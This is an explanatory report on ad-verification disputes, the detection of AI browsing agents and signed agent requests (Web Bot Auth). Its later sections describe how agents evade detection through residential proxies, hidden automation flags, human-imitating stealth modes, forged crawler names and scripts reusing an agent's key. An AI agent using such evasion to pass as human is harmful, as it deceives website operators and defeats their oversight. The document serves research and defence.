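Activation includes pre-bid bot filtering and checks on whether a page suits the brand and whether anyone is likely to see the ad. Activation brings in the most money, although the Media Rating Council (MRC) has more confidence in filtering after ads are delivered. Revenue from platforms and websites grew by 56% between 2023 and 2025, while total revenue grew by 31%.

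Most advertisers pay DoubleVerify a fixed fee per thousand ads. In the third quarter of 2026 the number of ads it measured rose by 11% and the fee fell by 2% (Rijo, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, 2026), so the company was growing by measuring more ads. Integral Ad Science also sells to both advertisers and websites, and took $15.7 million from websites in the first quarter of 2024. HUMAN sells its accredited pre-bid product to DSPs and SSPs but not to advertisers.

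A checker paid per ad earns the same whether it finds bots or misses them, and better detection costs money. Pressure to be lenient, if there is any, probably comes from customers who sell ads, because a website that pays for a bot-detection tool does not want it to reject many visitors. Advertisers, who provide 90% of DoubleVerify's revenue, push for stricter detection, but they can only punish a checker for missing bots if they find out.

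### Why published fraud rates disagree

Integral Ad Science has put invalid traffic at about 1% of ads, and DoubleVerify has put it at 0.6% on campaigns that use its protection. Lunio, which sells protection against fake clicks, has reported that 17.62% of clicks on LinkedIn ads were invalid. Much of this gap could come from the companies using different denominators.

Suppose a campaign shows an ad 100,000 times, and bots account for 600 of those views. The invalid rate measured by impressions is 0.6%. If people click once in every 200 views, their 99,400 views produce 497 clicks. If the bots click 106 times, or slightly more than once in every six views, they account for 106 of 603 clicks, so the invalid rate measured by clicks is 17.6%. The choice of denominator could therefore explain the whole gap, but this example doesn't show that it does, because the companies measured different campaigns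 and the bots' real click rate is unknown.

Selection matters too. Advertisers who hire a click-fraud company probably include many who already suspected a problem, which would raise Lunio's figure. Campaigns that use DoubleVerify's filter have already turned many bots away, which lowers its figure, and the filter's blind spots lower it further. Suppose that a verification company screens a million ad slots, that 50,000 of them would go to bots, and that its methods can recognise half of those bots:

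1. The pre-bid filter stops 20,000 of the 25,000 bots it could recognise.
2. The advertiser buys the other 980,000 slots.
3. The post-serve check finds the remaining 5,000 recognisable bots and reports a rate of 0.5%.
4. The true rate is 3.1%, because 30,000 of the ads went to bots.

DoubleVerify's two checks miss the same kinds of fraud, so a low fraud rate on a campaign it protects is weak evidence that the protection works. Each company also benefits from the rate it published, since DoubleVerify's low rate suggests that its filter is effective and Lunio's high rate suggests that advertisers need its filter.

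None of these rates shows how often a bot that visits a page receives an ad. DoubleVerify (2025) reports that known bots receive less than 0.03% of programmatic ads when its pre-bid filter is on. That could be true even if every known bot that visited a page received an ad, as long as such visits were rare. Measuring how often the checks fail requires starting with a set of bot visits and counting how many received ads.

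### Three sets of known bots

On 28 March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses ad purchases for advertisers, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. The study used records from three web crawlers, which together held over a petabyte of data on more than two million websites and covered more than seven years. Bots had made every visit, so Adalytics did not need its own detector. It had the kind of sample that Google's engineers told Tuzhilin was hard to obtain, although it contained only bots.

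| Crawler | Purpose | How it presents itself |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how websites are built | Declares itself a bot; on the industry's bot list since 2013; runs from Google's data centres |
| URLScan.io | Scans suspicious links for security researchers | Usually looks like an ordinary Chrome browser |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Visits about seven million websites a month for benign reasons | Looks like an ordinary browser and sometimes uses household addresses |

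Some websites use a tool from Integral Ad Science that labels each visitor as valid or invalid, and the crawlers had recorded the labels. The tool labelled 17% of HTTP Archive's visits as valid according to the study's summary, or 16% according to its main text. It labelled 77% of URLScan's visits as valid in a sample covering more than 1,200 websites from 2019 to 2024.

The HTTP Archive result is the more serious one, because a routine check against the shared list should catch that crawler every time. The errors were also uneven. HTTP Archive visited the Washington Post's website every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and the tool labelled it valid in 22 of those 32 months. On a single URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the tool returned 57 results, 17 of them "valid". This unevenness suggests a fault in how the tool was installed or which data reached it, since the tool would probably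 have missed a hard-to-recognise bot more consistently. In AdExchanger's *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots, says Adalytics*, a bot-detection expert said that once a company has identified a bot, it should catch every later visit with the same fingerprint.

Ads sometimes reached bots even when the tool recognised them. In April 2023 it labelled URLScan invalid on a Tripadvisor page, but Google and the Trade Desk, a DSP, still delivered an Air New Zealand ad to it. The ad's code referred to a charge for Integral Ad Science's own filter against suspicious activity.

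Adalytics also found ads from thousands of brands, including the US Navy, in the three crawlers' records. It said that the study did not estimate how many ads go to bots overall or determine who was at fault, and it warned that code in an ad can be misleading about who paid for what. The 17% and 77% figures cover one company's tool for websites, so they are not error rates for DoubleVerify, for HUMAN or for the filters that advertisers buy. The test also included no people, so a tool that called every visitor a bot would have scored perfectly. The study therefore cannot show whether Integral Ad Science was letting some bots through in order to reject fewer real readers.

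### What the replies answered

The Media Rating Council replied on 11 April 2025, mainly arguing that its standard requires filtering after an ad has been served, so an ad that reached a bot is not evidence that an accredited company broke the rules. It thought that ads served and later filtered out might account for a large majority of what Adalytics had seen.

It also explained why a correct list may not stop an ad from being served to a bot. DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply files or databases of IP addresses, user agent strings and device identifiers linked to invalid traffic. A DSP or SSP decides which of these to look up, and the rules for bid requests recommend including the IP address and user agent but do not require it. If a DSP looks up only the IP address, a bot that identifies itself in its user agent string can get through unless its address is also on the list. The MRC's audits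 do not cover these decisions or billing.

The reply defends the audits more convincingly than the tools. Auditors had never examined the Integral Ad Science tool that produced the 17% and 77% figures, or its pre-bid detection, which the company planned to submit for audit in 2025. The MRC had not tested the individual examples either. It accepted that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected, and pointed out that DSPs, SSPs and websites could check the shared lists of known bots themselves at little risk.

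Bloomberg and several Arena Group sites already withheld ads from any visitor whose user agent string named a known bot. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots made up 25–30% of visits to its sites, and sometimes more than 40%, and that withholding ads from them had no real long-term cost. Other websites, including those of the New York Times and USA Today, showed ads to visitors that declared themselves bots. The companies that served these ads could therefore have stopped at least some of them without advanced detection.

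DoubleVerify reviewed all 115 ad examples in the report. It found no sign of its measurement in 62 of them, and another ten were too old for it to have kept the records. It matched the other 43 and said it had marked them all invalid after delivery. For the examples from 2024, it found that pre-bid filtering had been off or unavailable, often because the ads belonged to test campaigns.

The first finding seriously weakens the report, because more than half of the examples could not have shown a failure by DoubleVerify. The other 43 are reasonable evidence that DoubleVerify's post-serve check recognises URLScan, which accounted for over 90% of the examples. But even if those 43 were a random sample, success in all 43 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, and only DoubleVerify can see the records.

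DoubleVerify also objected that Adalytics had not clearly distinguished declared bots from URLScan, whose chief executive confirmed that it does not announce itself. This is a fair criticism of the report's emphasis and of some press coverage, but it does not affect the 17% figure, because HTTP Archive does declare itself. URLScan could also be detected. In November 2024 a website that paid for DoubleVerify's service sent copies of the URLScan bot to its own pages, and the Wall Street Journal reported that DoubleVerify missed 21% of the visits. DoubleVerify called this a strong result for a bot built to look human. Integral Ad Science's tool had missed 77% in another test, but the two tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

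### Who was billed

Adalytics wrote that its clients' log files and invoices suggested that advertisers had paid for ads served to declared bots. It did not publish those records, and its published results are based on public data. DoubleVerify answered that it removes such ads from the "billable" count in its own reports. However, the DSP bills the advertiser, and DoubleVerify says that the advertiser then reconciles that bill with DoubleVerify's count.

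Ad buyers told the Journal that they rarely sought refunds because the checkers reported so few bots. DoubleVerify says that known or routine bots slip past its pre-bid filter on less than 0.3% of ads. For a million ads at $7 per thousand, the refund would be at most $21 of the $7,000 spent, which is less than it costs to request. On $10 million of spending, it could reach $30,000. A low reported rate can therefore discourage advertisers from seeking the refunds that are supposed to make late filtering harmless.

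Besides the website's price for an ad, an advertiser may pay one fee for a pre-bid filter and another for measurement. Guidance from the IAB and Integral Ad Science, quoted by Adalytics, says that the pre-bid fee applies only to winning bids. If that holds generally, the advertiser owes the filter's fee on an ad that the filter should have blocked but let through. DoubleVerify said that one advertiser whose ad carried code for DoubleVerify's bot filter had neither switched the filter on nor paid for it. The code is therefore unreliable evidence of a charge, but this case does not show what advertisers who had switched the filter on paid.

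Refunds also depend on who hired the checker. When the website in the November 2024 test let ads go to its own bots, DoubleVerify said that reconciling the bill was the website's job because the website was its client. Determining whether the ads were refunded would require the checker's verdict, the DSP's invoice and any later credit for the same ads, and those records belong to different companies.

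### DoubleVerify v. Adalytics

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland in May 2025, alleging false advertising, defamation, unfair competition, injurious falsehood (harmful untruths about a company's products) and interference with its business relationships. Adalytics called the suit "a textbook effort by a large corporation" to silence protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. It also argued that DoubleVerify did not dispute the central finding that ads had gone to bots.

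On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang dismissed the interference claim, which DoubleVerify may revise, and let the others proceed. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not find that the report was false. He noted that most of the statements DoubleVerify challenged were not alleged to be literally untrue. DoubleVerify claims that its pre-bid service stops 99% of routine invalid traffic, which implies that some ads still reach bots.

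Judge Chuang let the defamation claim proceed because he thought a reasonable reader could conclude from Adalytics's report that DoubleVerify's filter does not work and that its customers pay for the bots it misses. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* quotes him as saying that the report "reads more like an analysis of other products" than an advertisement. He still let the false-advertising claim proceed because DoubleVerify alleged that Adalytics competes with it and publishes such reports to win clients. DoubleVerify will have to prove this motive to succeed on that claim.

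The law professor Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, explains why Adalytics' defences failed. The report's caveats did not specifically disclaim the implication that customers had paid for bots. Chuang also declined to treat the report as protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. DoubleVerify alleged that Adalytics had sent a draft to journalists but never asked DoubleVerify for comment, and Chuang counted this as a sign of intent. He found the allegations of intent sufficient, though not "overly compelling".

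A university researcher who sells nothing would be much less exposed to the false-advertising claim. Defamation by implication remains a risk for anyone, because it does not require the parties to compete. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking the company for comment and by stating what they did not measure. In this case, that would have meant stating that the study had not examined post-serve filtering or established who paid.

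Some of the risk is harder to avoid. Verification companies keep their methods and most of their records confidential, so outsiders have to infer how a filter performs from what is visible online. The company can then dispute the inference with records that nobody else can see. DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) rebutted the Adalytics report eleven weeks before it came out. The court treated an early article, apparently this one, as putting Adalytics on notice, so a company that hears about a study in progress could strengthen a later lawsuit by objecting in advance.

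Adalytics also has commercial interests. In September 2026 BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 ad-trading platforms, began offering Adalytics' audits to its selling partners at no cost (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). Becoming part of the system it criticises may expose Adalytics to some of the same pressures as the older checkers. The MRC pointed out that Adalytics competes with companies it writes about and is not audited, but also said it had used Adalytics' reports to press the services it audits for more rigour and transparency.

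### Shareholders and new owners

Investors also sued DoubleVerify. A class action filed on 22 May 2025 against the company and two of its officers was ongoing when the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse (2025) reviewed it that July. A separate derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on a company's behalf, alleged that DoubleVerify had "overbilled its customers" for ads served to declared bots. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* notes that the derivative complaint relies on the Journal's reporting and Adalytics' study. It therefore adds no independent evidence about billing, though a court case could force the company to produce some.

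A change of ownership may end a shareholder's derivative suit, because shareholders who have been bought out no longer own part of the company and usually cannot continue one. Manfredi's *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition* (2026) reports that Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify on 30 November 2026. Law360's *Vista Equity Hit With Stockholder Suit Over $1.7B IAS Sale* reports that a former shareholder of Integral Ad Science alleges that the company's $1.7 billion sale to affiliates of the investment firm Novacap was partly meant to stop shareholders from continuing such a suit.

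Nielsen now owns DoubleVerify, the company that is suing Adalytics. DoubleVerify keeps its name and operates separately from Nielsen's other businesses, according to afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026), but it will no longer publish accounts. Its 2025 figures are therefore probably the last full-year public record of who pays it and how much.

### Evidence on checkers' incentives

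No experiment has tested how payment affects ad verification companies, but researchers have studied other checkers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites' privacy seals with independent ratings of the sites' safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman argued this was because TRUSTe did little checking and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

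The study was observational, so it does not show that the websites' payments caused the lax checking. Its findings carry over best to badges that a company applies for and then displays to strangers. A register that charged operators to certify their AI agents would work in much the same way, and careless checking could attract the operators who most needed to look respectable. MRC accreditation is less vulnerable because accountants test the company's systems every year.

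*Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015) compared shops that hire outside specialists to police their affiliates with shops that use their own marketing staff. Outside specialists were better at excluding affiliates who clearly broke the rules, while staff were better at excluding borderline ones, whose practices hurt the shop without plainly breaking a rule. Edelman and Brandi attributed the first result to expertise and the second to the staff's stronger incentive to protect the shop's money.

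Shops chose their own arrangement, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But the setting is similar to ad verification, and the pattern fits the disputes above. Outside checkers have the data and skill to recognise a botnet, but an advertiser's own staff have more reason to check that refunds arrive. AI agents will produce many borderline cases, which outside specialists may judge less well than in-house staff.

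The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

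- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives rather than skill explain the difference. The plants also cut their pollution.

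The old Gujarat system most closely resembles ad verification where a website or SSP pays for checks on its own traffic. It is a weaker guide to the larger part of the business, where the advertiser pays and would normally want the truth. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise a plant that failed its audit, whereas the MRC can only withhold accreditation.

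Repeat measurement is the part the ad industry could copy most easily. Nobody can measure a bot's visit twice, but an auditor could get much the same effect by testing each filter on a mix of known bots and known people, and the MRC's rules seem to allow such tests. If advertisers, websites and platforms paid into a common fund that based part of each checker's fee on its test score, checkers would earn more for being accurate, which they don't under a flat fee per thousand ads.

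## 2025–2026: telling AI browsing agents from people

In 2006 Tuzhilin could not say how often Google's filters were wrong, because nobody had a set of clicks already known to be genuine or fake. Researchers can easily make such a set for AI browsing agents by building a website, sending agents to it, and asking people to do the same tasks. They can then check whether a detector tells the two apart. Several university teams did this in 2026 and reported near-perfect scores, but they had trained their detectors on examples of every agent in the test, an advantage a live website seldom has.

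### Ordinary browsers and household addresses

Websites used to have several simple ways to spot automation, such as a data-centre address, a bot's name in the user agent string, or a failed CAPTCHA. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche et al., 2026) tested six AI agents on nine test websites with common defences of this kind. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got past all of them, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. Both run on the user's own computer. Some of the defences were weak even against simple tools. Cloudflare's free bot setting let in cURL, a download program that identifies itself by name, apparently because the requests came from university addresses with a good reputation.

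Cloud agents can have household IP addresses too. Hosting companies owned 88% of the addresses that ChatGPT Agent used in these tests, but only 1% of Skyvern's and 2% of those used by the cloud version of Browser Use. The operators of the last two route their traffic through residential proxies, which are relays on home internet connections.

Automation signals inside the browser have weakened as well. Since 2018 a web standard has required any browser under a program's control to set a flag that pages can read. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports in *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) that Microsoft changed its automation tool Playwright in June 2025 so that the flag reads "false" when an AI agent is controlling the browser. DataDome also found that Google had closed off a common way of detecting automated control of Chrome.

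### How many agents announce themselves

If websites cannot easily spot agents, the agents' operators could still announce them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for this in the public documentation of 30 widely used agents:

- Seven published a stable user agent string and the IP addresses their agent uses, so that a website can check one against the other.
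- Six explicitly used a Chrome-like user agent string with home or local addresses.
- Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so an agent may behave better or worse than its entry suggests. Thirteen of the 30 agents are workflow tools for businesses and may rarely visit outside websites. According to DataDome, 80% of agents do not identify themselves properly. That is close to the 23 of 30 (77%) that published no checkable addresses, although the two figures measure different things.

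Operators have a reason not to disclose their agents, because websites can block agents that identify themselves. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots on their test website, six of their seven agents completed every task. Cloudflare blocked the seventh, Manus, which was listed in Cloudflare's own directory of verified bots. The researchers think it was blocked because it had identified itself.

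Some operators also dispute that their agents must identify themselves to websites. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant". Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Wang and colleagues designed their classifier, FP-Agent, to work even when agents don't announce themselves. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 runs, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. The 56 students contributed 546 sessions of the same tasks. The researchers added 50 behavioural features, such as the time between key presses, to the 418 browser features. They trained the classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It had to assign each session to one of eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

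The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. They fall when a classifier puts sessions in a class where they don't belong or misses sessions that do. The last column shows the scores from training on two tasks and testing on the third.

| Features | Same tasks in training and testing | Task missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
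| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Behaviour distinguished agents from people so well because the agents filled in forms differently. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole blocks of text. Claude for Chrome changed a field's contents without pressing any keys. When the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. People typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Some agents also gave inconsistent signals. For example, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while pasting with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut.

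*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reported 100% accuracy with six agents, 30 runs of each, and 30 people. It used four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection, the headers sent with each request, and behaviour on the page. The pages included tests, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Only Browser Use and the open-source agent AutoGen clicked it.

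The classifier correctly identified every session from behaviour alone, and 77–86% of sessions from each of the other three kinds of evidence. It never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent from connection or header data. Gemini's traffic was almost identical to that of Claude and ChatGPT.

Behavioural data takes time to collect, however. FP-Agent's accuracy levelled off after about one minute when it used both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone, when the agents had usually already finished. A page's first ads load long before either point, so a detector like this is better suited to removing agents' ad views from a bill afterwards than to keeping ads from agents. A shop could still use it before checkout.

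### What the perfect scores leave out

Both studies tested too few people to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. Kang and colleagues' classifier mislabelled none of 30 people, but a detector that wrongly flags one person in ten would have about a 4% chance of the same result. Wang and colleagues' test set contained about 109 human sessions, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% would have about a 5% chance of classifying them all correctly. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, although the same students did each task several times.

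The choice of computers also made detection easier. All 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues used the researchers' laptop, so recognising a "person" from connection data partly meant recognising that one machine. Wang and colleagues ran the local agents on three of their own computers, while the students used theirs. The browser features could therefore separate agents from people by machine, which may be why they helped so much on the unseen tasks. On real websites, agents and people often use the same laptop.

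The tasks may also have made some agents easier to identify. In Kang and colleagues' study, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and the behaviour features included which pages a session had visited. The classifier could therefore have distinguished those four from people without using data on typing or pointer movement.

FP-Agent's seven detections and Cloudflare's one are also not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues had trained FP-Agent on hundreds of runs by each agent it was tested on, and they tested only Cloudflare's free product. FP-Agent is not designed to name any agent other than those seven. Neither team tested whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent recognises the next version, and ChatGPT Agent's browser features changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data.

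Detectors with no category for agents can miss many of them. Choudhary, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to separate people from older kinds of bot, then showed them 1,025 sessions by Claude. Three of the four labelled 30–39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained on examples of it, their models caught every session, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's pointer movements.

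This worked because the automation tool, Playwright, leaves out some of the events that a physical mouse produces. The detectors did not rely on traces of the model's reasoning. Choudhary and colleagues expect that an agent controlling the computer by another route would probably escape detection.

The agents in the studies by Wang and Kang mostly made no special effort to hide. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that the released version of FP-Agent recognised automated browsers in their ordinary state but classified them as human once the researchers made them imitate people. Fayolle and colleagues found, however, that the "stealth" modes of two agents often made them easier to spot, because the altered settings contradicted one another. Their human baseline came from just two of the authors' computers.

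### A third of the flagged visitors are people

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose that 2% of a website's 100,000 visits come from agents, and that its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people:

1. There are 2,000 agents, and the detector flags 1,900 of them.
2. There are 98,000 people, and it flags 980 of them.
3. It flags 2,880 visits in all, of which 34% are by people.

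Someone who hears that the detector "wrongly flags 1% of people" might expect 1% of the flagged visits to be mistakes. The share is far larger because there are 49 times as many people as agents. It changes a great deal with the numbers:

| Agents' share of visits | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
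| 1.25% | 1% | 1,188 | 988 | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1,900 | 98 | 5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 1,900 | 2,646 | 58% |

The second row uses a real figure from Rijo (2026), *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, which reports that AI agents, including AI companies' crawlers, made 1.25% of requests to DataDome customers' sites in the year to June 2026. The last row uses the highest false-alarm rate that FP-Agent's test could not confidently rule out. At that rate, most flagged visitors would be people.

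Whether these errors matter depends on what the website does with flagged visitors. If it only removes their views from an advertiser's bill, it loses about $5 on the 980 people, at half a cent of revenue per view. If it is a shop where one visitor in 50 spends $100, turning those people away loses about $1,960 in sales, plus any purchases the 1,900 agents would have made. A shop would do better to ask flagged visitors to log in or confirm the order.

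### Live websites and forged names

Most websites do not seem to check closely for bots. In June 2026 DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) found that 65.3% of the sites stopped none of the ten, 5.5% stopped every basic bot, and 2.4% stopped all ten.

DataDome sells bot protection, so alarming figures help its business. The design of the test probably raised them, because website owners want strangers and search engines to read their homepages and may put their defences on login and checkout pages instead. DataDome also reports that the share of websites with full protection fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2026, but it changed both the websites and the bots between tests. The previous edition (DataDome, 2025) reported that widely used vendors' tools caught between 6% and 42%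 of its test bots, but left DataDome's own product out of the comparison. The finding about basic bots is still hard to dismiss entirely, because stopping them takes little skill.

Websites that admit only some bots have to deal with forged names. Many sites welcome well-known AI bots, which gives impostors a reason to copy those bots' names into a user agent string. In its review of early 2026, DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent, a Meta crawler, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Together these made up well under 1% of the nearly 8 billion AI-agent requests that DataDome recorded in January and February. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of forgery, at nearly 2.4% of the requests made in its name. According to DataDome, forgery of agents'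 names rose by 45% between February and July.

A website can catch a forged name by checking whether the request came from an IP address that the named company has published. This works for cloud agents and crawlers whose operators publish their addresses, but not for an agent on a user's laptop, because the operator does not know the laptop's address in advance. When DataDome visited about 700,000 websites under a ChatGPT-style name, 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it. That figure is weak evidence of how many checked the name, since many of the sites would have admitted any visitor.

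Forgery can also distort sales credit. In mid-January 2026, DataDome recorded nearly 600,000 requests that appeared to follow links from chatgpt.com but came from bots copying web pages. One session opened 109 product pages in five seconds. These figures would have misled a shop that used them to decide how much to spend on appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

### Watching everyone to find a few

To look for the 2,000 agents in the example, the website would have to record how 98,000 people type, scroll and move the pointer. These records can identify individuals. In a study cited by Kang and colleagues, Crichton and colleagues followed more than 150,000 users over two years and found that a user loses 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. FP-Agent needs about as long to reach its best accuracy, so a website that collects enough data to recognise an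 agent may also be able to recognise a returning visitor who has deleted their cookies.

The researchers guarded against this risk in their own studies. Wang and colleagues scrambled the students' IP addresses before storing them. Kang and colleagues lent participants a laptop so that their server would not record the participants' own addresses, but this weakened the test because every participant then used the same machine. A website could analyse typing inside the visitor's browser and collect only the result, but a visitor who controls the browser could then forge it.

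Detectors may also be more likely to mistake certain people for agents. Someone who dictates text, navigates by keyboard or fills in forms with a password manager will produce few key presses or pointer movements, as some agents do. Tests with undergraduates or with a single borrowed laptop are unlikely to show how often detectors misclassify such users.

### Recognising the agent but not its user

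An agent's behaviour can reveal which AI model runs it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the same agent software on Wikipedia and Amazon, recording only what each did on the page. A classifier identified the models with F1 scores from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues moved the models to different agent software, accuracy fell to near chance, and it recovered to 74–81% only when they trained the classifier on both. The classifier had therefore learned to recognize combinations of model and software. It was also poor at detecting models it had not been trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues treat the result as a security problem, because a malicious website that can identify the visiting model can show it text already known to mislead it.

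None of this identifies the person using the agent. Two people who send the same agent to buy the same shoes would leave much the same trace, because the software does the typing. A website may therefore learn more from behavioural monitoring about people who visit it themselves than about people who send agents.

An agent's name is more useful for tracing its user when a company runs the agent. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent and has a record of the user's account, but knowing that an agent is Skyvern doesn't help identify a person who installed it at home.

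A website can correctly identify the source of a request without learning who caused it. DataDome describes a request to a financial news website that came from one of OpenAI's published IP addresses, was labeled GPTBot, and contained an attempt to break into the site's database. The website could establish that the request came through OpenAI's systems, but it would need OpenAI's records to learn who, if anyone, had caused the software to send it.

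## 2025–2026: agents that sign their requests

Websites could avoid much of the guesswork of behavioural detection if operators identified their agents in a way that impostors could not copy. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the operator signs each of its agent's requests with a private key, and any website can check the signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

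### From key to signed request

Suppose that the shoe-buying agent runs in the cloud and that its operator owns operator.example. The scheme works like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on operator.example.
2. When the agent requests a page from shop.example, its software uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, the operator's address, a creation time and an expiry time.
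3. The agent sends the signature and these details along with the request.
4. The shop fetches the public key from operator.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The shop checks that the signature fits the key and has not expired.

Abbreviated, and with the times in readable form, the request looks like this:

```
GET /running-shoes
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: operator.example
Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent; created 12:00:00; expires 12:01:00; key ba3e64
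Signature: k7Xq...
```

An agent can write any name in the Signature-Agent line, just as a bot can in its user agent string. The shop can rely on the name only after it has fetched the file from operator.example and found a key there that verifies the signature.

The shop also has to record which website each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on attacker.example and visits the shop once, so the shop stores the key. The attacker then signs another request with that key but writes operator.example in the Signature-Agent line. A shop that looks up keys by number alone would find the stored key, accept the signature and hold operator.example responsible. The real operator could not detect this, because the shop never fetched the operator's file.

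Sometimes the shop cannot fetch the file. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat these requests as unverified, a separate category from valid and invalid, much as the Media Rating Council has measurers report "unknown" for impressions they cannot judge.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key on operator.example signed certain parts of the request. The signature must cover at least the shop's domain name and the operator's address, so it can leave out the page and the order. If it does, anyone who saw the request could attach its signature to a different request to the same shop until the signature expired, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of up to 24 hours. Websites could catch this reuse by requiring a one-time number in each signature, but Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*,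 had not seen any website or filtering company check for one.

The number of pairs in an order is normally in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a digest (a short code calculated from the contents). If the shop and the operator later disagreed about whether the agent had ordered one pair or ten, a minimal signature would be valid for either order.

The signature does not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because websites could use the keys to track people. To find out who sent the agent, the shop would need the operator's records or a delegation credential, which is a verifiable record of what a user authorised an agent to do.

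It also does not establish the agent's purpose or good conduct. An operator can publish a description of its agent, but writes the description itself. If websites block operator.example for misbehaviour, the operator can register another domain and start again. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

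### Scripts with an agent's key

A valid signature does not show that an AI model is acting. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, just as a bot can log in with a person's password. They think this matters to services open to agents, because each action by a model costs money, while a script can submit junk almost for free.

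They propose testing for a model much as a CAPTCHA tests for a person. The service generates a report of about 800 words from a template and asks a question that requires understanding it. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21 and 4 out of 100 correctly. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text by which AI companies usually charge) per question.

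The test raises the cost of abuse only if services repeat it often. A script could use a model to answer one question and then make 1,000 submissions on its own, averaging fewer than two tokens per submission. Xu and Li acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that an attacker who saw enough questions might work out the templates, which neither of the two scripts in their experiment attempted.

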